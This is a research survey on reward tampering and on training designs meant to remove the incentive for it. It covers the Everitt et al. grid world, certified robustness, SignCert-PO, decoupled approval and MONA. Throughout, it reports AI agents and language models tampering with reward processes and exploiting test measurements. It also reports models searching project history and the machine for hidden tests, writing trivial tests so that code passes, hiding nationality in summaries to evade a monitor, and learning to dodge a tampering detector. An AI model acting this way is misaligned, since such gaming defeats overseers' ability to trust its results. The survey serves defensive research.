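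In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing tests that feed a program many random inputs, and proved that the program would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project also produced an interpreter for a subset of Python, checked with the verification tool Verus. CaMeL runs its plans with the same kind of interpreter.

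In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026) described how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. The proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

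A security proof for CaMeL would have to show that the interpreter checks every tool call against the policy, and that every value inherits the tags of the values used to compute it. Proving that the interpreter never crashes would not be enough. The proof would not need to cover either language model, because both properties must hold whatever the models write.

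## Reward tampering and what a certified reward model can prevent

CaMeL protects an agent from text that outsiders write. An agent can also undermine its own task if it is trained to get a high score and its actions can affect whatever produces the score. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. The reward process consists of a program that computes the reward, the sensors or other data that feed the program, and often a way for the user to update it. When no formula can score the task, as with writing a good summary, the program is usually a learned reward model. Developers train this neural network on people's choices between pairs of answers to give the preferred answer the higher score.

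### Two kinds of tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on its own reward process. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this program. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the program receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving.

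Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the reward is

θ_d · (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r · (rocks in the goal area),

where the intended values are θ_d = 1 and θ_r = −1. The program starts with these values the wrong way round, so it rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both values. The grid also has two switches, and stepping on one flips the sign of θ_d or θ_r.

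An agent that maximises its measured reward sets the values of both diamonds and rocks to 1 and then collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it receives 2, although the intended reward is 0. The agent also tampers if it walks around the user to keep the wrong values in place, because the designers were relying on the user to correct them.

In the input-tampering version, the reward depends on how many diamonds the agent's camera shows in the goal area. The agent can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It earns the most by filling all four visible squares with fakes and walking to the goal area, without moving any real diamonds.

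### Exploiting a reward that is left intact

Tampering differs from exploiting a badly specified reward. Suppose the grid had no user and no switches, and the program rewarded rocks by mistake. An agent that collected rocks would get a high reward for the wrong result without interfering with the reward process. Similarly, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites evidence that longer answers can account for much of the apparent improvement from training on human preferences. A language model that pads its answers is exploiting the reward model. It would be tampering if it edited the reward model's file. "Reward hacking" is a common name for both.

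The boundary depends on what the designers intended. A list of the grid's squares and rewards doesn't show which squares belong to the reward process, so Everitt and colleagues have to specify this separately. Input tampering is a borderline case that they also count as gaming the reward program.

### Reading the incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which variables an agent's decisions can affect and which of these affect its reward. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

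For the grid with switches, the diagram has a square for the agent's first action, a circle for the positions of the objects afterwards, a circle for the values of θ_d and θ_r, and a diamond for the next reward. Two routes lead from the action to the reward:

action → positions → reward,

action → θ values → reward.

The designers want the agent to use the route through the positions. The agent tampers when it steps on a switch, which uses the route through the θ values. In the camera version, the tampering route is action → fakes on the lens → camera image → reward.

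An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The θ values lie on such a path, so the agent may have an incentive to tamper with them. If the switches did not exist and the agent had no other way to affect the θ values, it would have no such incentive, however capable it was, because the path would be broken. This guarantee comes from the system's structure, just as a classifier that never reads a feature is guaranteed to be unaffected by changes to that feature alone.

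When a variable affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might clean its camera lens for this reason if its reward does not depend directly on the image.

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. If the reward program already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it, although the diagram would still show the path. Ruling out an incentive also requires a complete diagram. An engineer who overlooks a way for the agent to reach the reward program will leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the agent has no incentive to tamper.

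### What certificates offer agents

Most certificates for agents deal with a different threat, in which an attacker slightly alters what the agent observes. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) makes the usual assumption that the attack does not change the environment's true state. The agent chooses an action based on the altered observation, and the reward depends on the true state and that action.

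Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The attacker has a budget B for the whole game, measured as the ℓ2 length of all the changes together. If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

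Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that normally wins 95% of its games therefore wins at least 74% if B equals σ, and at least 36% if B is twice σ. The formula is the same as for image classifiers, but it needed a new proof because an attacker in a game can react to earlier noise and actions. Kumar and colleagues showed that in the worst case the attacker gains nothing by reacting and can use the whole budget to change a single number in the first observation.

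They tested the method on the Atari games Pong and Freeway and on two simple control tasks, using 10,000 games for each estimate. In Pong and in a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the guaranteed average reward was higher than an undefended agent's measured reward under attack. But the Pong result covers only a single round, and the certificates did not scale to a full game. An attacker who changes every observation by e uses a total budget of e times the square root of the number of steps. If e is a tenth of σ, the agent that wins 95% of its games is guaranteed to win at least 74% when games last 100 steps, but only 36% when they last 400.

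*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also certifies single actions, using the gap between the estimated values of the best action and the runner-up. If the attack at each step stays below the smallest certified radius in the game, no action changes. For larger attacks, the method follows every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause and reports the lowest total reward. This search works only when the environment is not random. In tests of nine training methods, the guarantees were much stronger on Freeway than on Pong, where only small attacks left a guaranteed reward above zero.

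Training can improve these guarantees. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained agents to widen the gap between the best two actions. This doubled the guaranteed reward in one version of the pole-balancing task and produced smaller gains on Atari games. Li and colleagues found that penalising variable results during training generally raised the guarantee, but too strong a penalty made agents overcautious and lowered it.

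Smoothing gives statistical guarantees, while *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train agents whose safety can be proved. The method passes the whole set of possible observations through the network and penalises the size of the resulting set of actions. A verifier could prove these agents safe under perturbations up to nine times as large as it could for ordinarily trained agents. On a navigation task, one verification tool took 1.99 seconds for an agent trained this way and 423.45 seconds for a standard one. The networks have only two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units, and the proofs require a model of how the environment behaves. Such proofs are not yet feasible for the more complex simulated robots common in reinforcement learning research.

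These guarantees are all lower bounds on the measured reward, so they don't address tampering. An agent that reliably set its own reward to the maximum would have a very high certified bound.

### Certifying the reward model

Certification could instead apply to the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for language models that comes close, called SignCert-PO. During training, the language model writes several answers to each prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so a wrong sign pushes the model in the wrong direction.

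The last layer of the reward model computes a weighted sum of a list of features h. The smallest change to these weights that flips the sign of an answer's advantage A has length

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where h̄ is the group's average feature list. This is the formula for a linear classifier's certified radius, with the weights changing instead of the input. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the trainer wants to allow for. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an answer's features lie at a distance of 2 from the average. An advantage of 0.5 gives Δ = 0.25, and the answer keeps 60% of its influence. An advantage of 0.1 gives Δ = 0.05 and a factor of −1, so the update reverses.

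Ono and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. It scored summaries from Pythia 1B, a small language model, above human-written ones 60.0% of the time after training with SignCert-PO, compared with 21.0% after ordinary training. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, another small model, SignCert-PO made almost no difference (66.0% against 66.9%). Such training normally penalises the model for drifting far from the original language model. When that penalty was very small, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

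The certificate covers small errors in the reward model's last layer but not changes to the answers the model scores. A certificate for such changes could be a Lipschitz constant. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses such a constant in a proof, but as an assumption about the true reward, which nobody can check directly.

### Why a certified reward model does not stop tampering

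Suppose developers did build a reward model with a small, proven Lipschitz constant. The agent could still tamper with the reward, for three reasons.

During training, the agent chooses the reward model's inputs. A robustness certificate covers only inputs near a given starting point, and the agent has no starting point it must stay near. It can produce any answer or bring about any situation within its power, and training favours whichever ones score highest.

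The agent can also change the input by any amount. A Lipschitz constant of 1 allows the reward to rise by 0.1 when the input moves by 0.1, and by 55 when it moves by 55. A small sticker can move a camera image that far, and the fake diamonds in the grid world are such stickers. The agent's changes may be limited, for example if it cannot touch the camera, but then that limit provides much of the protection.

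Finally, tampering can change the reward function itself rather than its input. In the grid world, moving one object into or out of the goal area changes the reward by at most 1 if the θ values stay fixed, so the reward function is already very smooth. With five rocks in the goal area, though, changing θ_r from −1 to 1 raises the reward from −5 to 5 without moving anything. The certificate for the old function still holds, but the agent's reward now comes from a different function.

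A developer could try to cover this case by treating the reward model's weights as inputs too, as SignCert-PO does for the last layer. That would help against small errors in the weights, but an agent that can write to the weights file can replace them all.

### What smoothness and bounds can still do

A certified reward model can nevertheless make a badly specified reward harder to exploit. Suppose the reward model has Lipschitz constant L, the true reward has constant L*, and the two agree on some answer in the training data. At a distance d from that answer, they can differ by at most

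(L + L*) · d.

If both constants are 1, the error is at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. Small manipulations therefore gain little, and the agent has to move far from the training data to exploit a large error, which a penalty on drift discourages. L* is the weak point because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of an answer, and the true reward may then change abruptly.

A bounded reward limits the gain at any distance. The method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* uses as its reward the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer, which lies between 0 and 1. This rules out the rare, very large scores that can outweigh a penalty on drift. But if honest work gets a reward of 0.7 and tampering gets 1, the agent still gains by tampering. The bound also holds only while the agent cannot change the program that enforces it.

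These measures are useful because much of the reward hacking seen in practice doesn't tamper with the reward process. They slow the exploitation of errors near the training data, but they don't remove a path from the agent's actions to its reward.

### How current models behave

Tests have found that language models often look for ways around a task, although rates vary widely. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks that involve using software tools and counted how often they used an exploit. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9% for GPT-4o and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some exploits used leaked information or shortcuts aimed at the evaluator. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero also tried to change a task's constraints to succeed, especially on harder versions. Changing the constraints is closer to tampering. The paper also cites 2025 findings by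 METR, which evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the way tests measured time or performance.

A cheating rate of zero on one test is weak evidence about other situations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games containing four types of planted opportunities to cheat, such as logical bugs. Each model played five series of three games in each environment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 best combined little cheating with many honest wins, but a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Even among bugs of the same type, some were much easier to find and exploit, so cheating rates differed widely.

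*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) tested coding models on hard problems in software projects after the researchers had tried to remove every way to look up the answer. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, tried to recover deleted data from the version-control system, and scanned the computer for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. Most attempts were on the hardest problems. The study did not include GPT models because its test software did not support them.

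Looking up an answer is not tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense, because it leaves the grading unchanged. These benchmarks also test finished models, so a successful exploit changes a test score, not the reward used in training. But models probably learned to look up answers during training. *Coding or Cheating?* interprets the behavior as a shortcut learned in environments that leaked the answer, which persists when the leak is gone.

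## Training designs that remove the incentive to tamper

In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the agent has an incentive to tamper with the reward function because its actions can change the θ values, which affect its reward. A designer can remove this incentive by putting the reward process out of the agent's reach, or by changing the training objective so that the agent gains nothing from influencing that process. Hiding the reward process from the agent removes a different causal link and is less effective.

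### Which arrow each design cuts

Putting the reward process out of the agent's reach removes the arrow from the action to the θ values. In the grid, this means taking away the switches. On a real computer, a developer might encrypt the reward program or run it on a separate machine. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most of them. Isolation is also impossible when the reward comes from people the agent has to deal with. A personal assistant must talk to the user whose satisfaction it is meant to maximise, and it could gradually make that user easier to satisfy.

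Hiding the θ values removes the dotted arrow from them to the agent's next decision but leaves the path from action to reward open. If the agent steps on an invisible switch by chance and its reward rises, training makes that step more likely, so an agent can learn to tamper with something it can influence but cannot see. Hiding the values does close the longer path action → θ values → later action → positions → reward, in which the agent changes the θ values to steer its own later behaviour.

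Under a different training objective, future values of θ no longer affect the reward that the agent maximises. The agent can still step on the switches, but it gains nothing by doing so.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

At step k, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_t) over all later steps t, where S_t is the state of the world and θ_t is the reward parameters at step t. An agent using current-reward optimisation maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) instead. It predicts where a plan would lead and scores the result with its current reward function.

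The grid's program starts with θ_d = −1 and θ_r = 1. Suppose the agent considers flipping θ_d to 1 and then pushing one diamond and one rock into the goal area. An ordinary agent expects a reward of 2 per step from this plan. The plan is worth −1 + 1 = 0 under the current values, and pushing in the rock alone is worth 1.

The user may still correct the values later, and the agent will then pursue a different goal. If the agent takes this into account when it plans, it still has a reason to preserve the current values, because they would keep its later actions directed at its current goal. It therefore walks around the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as if it would always act on the current values, future values have no effect on the actions it plans for, so it has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the switches. Its direct route crosses the user's square, so the user corrects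 the values and the agent collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues need two assumptions to prove this for the agent that ignores future changes. The reward function must not affect the world directly. If other agents could read it, for example, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on future reward values. For the agent that plans for changes, they also assume that the reward values reveal nothing about what will happen next. Even then, this agent may want to preserve its reward function. Which agent is better depends on whether the designer cares more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to correct it.

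### Reward learning that the agent cannot influence

An agent that ignores future corrections cannot prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that let an agent prepare for corrections without giving it a reason to influence them.

In direct learning, the reward depends on what the user really wants, θ*, which is hidden and cannot be changed by any action. The user's words and actions are only evidence about θ*, so the agent can gain from the user's feedback only by making it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible.

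The assumptions resemble those for current-reward optimisation. The feedback must not directly affect the world or the reward, and θ* must not affect how the world changes. The designer must also specify how likely each piece of feedback is for each possible θ*, because the agent never observes θ* and so can't learn these probabilities from experience. One proposal assumes that users pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. Seeking information can also lead the agent to cause harm, for example by interrogating the user by force.

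In the other design, the agent optimizes the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, this policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the program to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its real actions can't change what the user would have chosen in that imagined world. But the agent has to estimate that choice, which requires users to respond to feedback situations in the same way in the real and imagined worlds. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined world.

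### Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs

These designs protect the reward function but not its input. An agent with a fixed reward function can still tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues propose computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. An agent that has put up a fake diamond can remember doing so, and it will predict better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are.

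The camera still affects the reward through the agent's beliefs, so this design relies on the agent's model of the world to discount faked images. The agent must also have no reason to corrupt that model. Everitt and colleagues show that this holds if the reward function is fixed, the model does not affect the world directly, and the agent plans as if the model would not change.

The reward function must also interpret the model's beliefs correctly. Suppose one model records 90% confidence that a task is done as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. Finally, the camera must sometimes show how the task is going, or the beliefs will contain nothing useful to reward.

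### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a method that works with standard training algorithms. A person rates actions by how desirable they are overall, including their long-term effects, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest expected rating at each step. The person does not rate the action that the agent takes. At each step:

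1. The agent draws an action a from its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses actions. It independently draws a second action k, the query, from the same policy.
2. The agent carries out a, and the person rates k.
3. The agent receives the rating, which a may have corrupted.
4. Training adjusts the probability of k in proportion to the rating received.

A tampering action can therefore raise a rating, but the credit goes to whichever action the person happened to be rating.

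Let δ(k) be the true rating of k, and suppose that taking action a adds c(a) to the rating, whatever the query is. Let π(k) be the probability of k under the policy, and let ∇ stand for the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The average update is then proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c(a)) · ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) · ∇log π(k)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into two factors because a and k are independent. Its second factor is

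Σ π(k) · ∇log π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption drops out, and the average update is the same as with honest ratings. In an ordinary algorithm, a and k are the same action. The term is then E[c(a) · ∇log π(a)], which does not split. It is the gradient of the expected corruption, so training pushes the agent to increase it.

A small example shows why the condition "whatever the query is" matters. Suppose the agent can either work, with a true rating of 1, or tamper, with a true rating of 0, and currently does each half the time. Tampering adds 10 to a rating. The policy has one adjustable number, and raising it makes tampering more likely. At even odds, ∇log π is 0.5 for tampering and −0.5 for working. The table shows the push towards tampering, which is this value times the rating received, for each of the four equally likely combinations.

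| Action taken | Action rated | Rating if tampering raises every rating | Push | Rating if tampering raises only its own | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 | −5.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | | | −0.25 | | 1 |

If tampering raises every rating, the average push toward tampering is −0.25, the same as with honest ratings, whereas an ordinary algorithm would give 2.25. If tampering raises only the ratings of tampering, the average push is 1, so the incentive to tamper returns. This would happen if a speech persuaded the user to approve of persuasive speeches. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and expect many real settings to violate their assumption.

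Decoupling still helps in such cases if tampering is rare. When the agent tampers with probability p, the average push in the last column becomes p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is negative when p is below 10%. The corruption does harm only when the agent takes the tampering action and draws it as the query in the same step, which happens with probability p². Uesato and colleagues suspect a similar argument could extend their guarantee, but have not proved it.

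### What the experiments found

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. The program stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry and throw. An episode counts as tampering if the stored value is ever off by more than 10. The ratings came from a network that had learned the value of each action from the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering.

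| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, feedback through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, feedback that cannot be corrupted | 6% | 14.8 |

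The last row is a baseline for accidental contact with the blocks, and the best decoupled agent matches it. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came with far-sighted ratings and step-by-step optimisation, before any decoupling. The approval agents tampered only when a block was on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. Each figure is an average of two training runs.

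The detector was a network trained on labelled examples, and it ended an episode when it flagged tampering. It caught every case of tampering by an agent not included in its training examples. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

### Ignoring effects that run through a delicate variable

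Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) set out a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, and several of these designs are instances of it. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent maximises only the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate part. To compute this effect, the designer replaces the delicate part with the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

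Their example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the objective treats the person as still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it gains nothing from moving the person but can still respond to where the person is.

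Current-reward optimisation treats the reward function as delicate and freezes it at its current value. The design based on an imagined harmless policy lets the reward function change as it would under that policy. Decoupled approval uses a separate sample drawn from the agent's own policy as the default.

An agent with no incentive to change something can still change it as a side effect. In a simulation of a system that recommends articles, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted, even under random recommendations, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. The objective is also difficult to calculate. Over more than one step, it combines the consequences of two different actions in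 one history, which no experiment can measure directly, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

### MONA

With path-specific objectives, the designer has to identify the delicate variable in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid this by cutting every path that leads through the future. Ordinary training credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it with

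immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base it on what actually happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

In the diagram, this removes the paths from an action through later states to later rewards. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by preparing a trick that increases later rewards. MONA therefore targets cheating that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough on its own.

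Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In the programming setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A second model rated whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a sorting task, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

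In the loan setting, the model summarised an application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers made the applicant's nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded answer, whereas the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Each decision earned 1 if it matched the rewarded answer and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The model trained with ordinary methods exceeded this without triggering the monitor, because it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The model trained with MONA averaged about 0.4, and swapping the nationality did not affect its decisions.

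The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) analysed the released results for neural network agents. Ordinary training led to this trick in 91.5% of cases, while MONA never led to it and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA also retrained an agent that began by always blocking the camera, so it can remove the trick as well as keep agents from discovering it.

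### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can match the best possible agent if its overseer forecasts perfectly, but with a real overseer it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players took for a blunder and later called brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most cheating and the possible harm was limited.

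Using real outcomes to improve the forecast can restore the incentive to tamper. In a version of the loan test, the researchers passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the resulting decision as the approval. The agent again learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to the hints. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and rewards each step based on it is doing ordinary training.

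The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the methods for addressing deception by AI agents. It is less clear whether MONA works with a learned overseer. Heath replaced the perfect forecast in Camera Dropbox with classifiers trained on examples of intended and cheating behaviour. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show that learned approval is safe. Longer training could make the agent more useful or lead it to cheat.

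### How much a diagram can guarantee

The proofs behind these designs can fail if the diagram omits an arrow. Uesato and colleagues found such a case in their own method. In the Q-learning version, the agent draws its action and query independently at each step, but both depend on its current policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent tampers more and also asks about tampering more. High ratings then coincide with queries about tampering, although neither causes the other. In a test with two actions, 98% of 100 runs learned to prefer the right action when the algorithm corrected for this correlation, compared with 15% without the correction.

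The guarantee can also fail when the agent relies on a proxy for a hidden variable. No action can change what a user really wants, but the agent works with an estimate of it. If the agent's rule for interpreting feedback doesn't account for pressure, it will treat a pressured user's "yes" as honest evidence. Approval has the same problem, because a rating is only a proxy for whether an action is good.

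The proofs also concern what training rewards, but a trained network may behave differently in new situations. The coding models, for example, kept searching for leaked answers after the leak had gone and the search no longer earned a reward. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not guarantee the absence of multi-step cheating. A model may have acquired goals from other parts of its training. Even an agent that optimises perfectly can set up a trick by accident, if the setup earns approval for another reason, and then exploit it one step later.

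Defenders of these designs accept such limits but argue that the alternatives are weaker. Farquhar and colleagues think it is much less dangerous for an agent to stumble on a trick than for training to search for one. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for the bacteria that survive it. The agent that learned to evade the tampering detector supports this comparison. Everitt and colleagues argue that a diagram shows designers assumptions they would otherwise miss, so they can check each one for the system they are building. Unlike a barrier, which has to withstand every new capability, a design whose assumptions hold gives even a more capable agent no reason to tamper.

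The designs can also work alongside detection. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a trained agent. If the detector plays no part in training, the agent does not learn to evade it.
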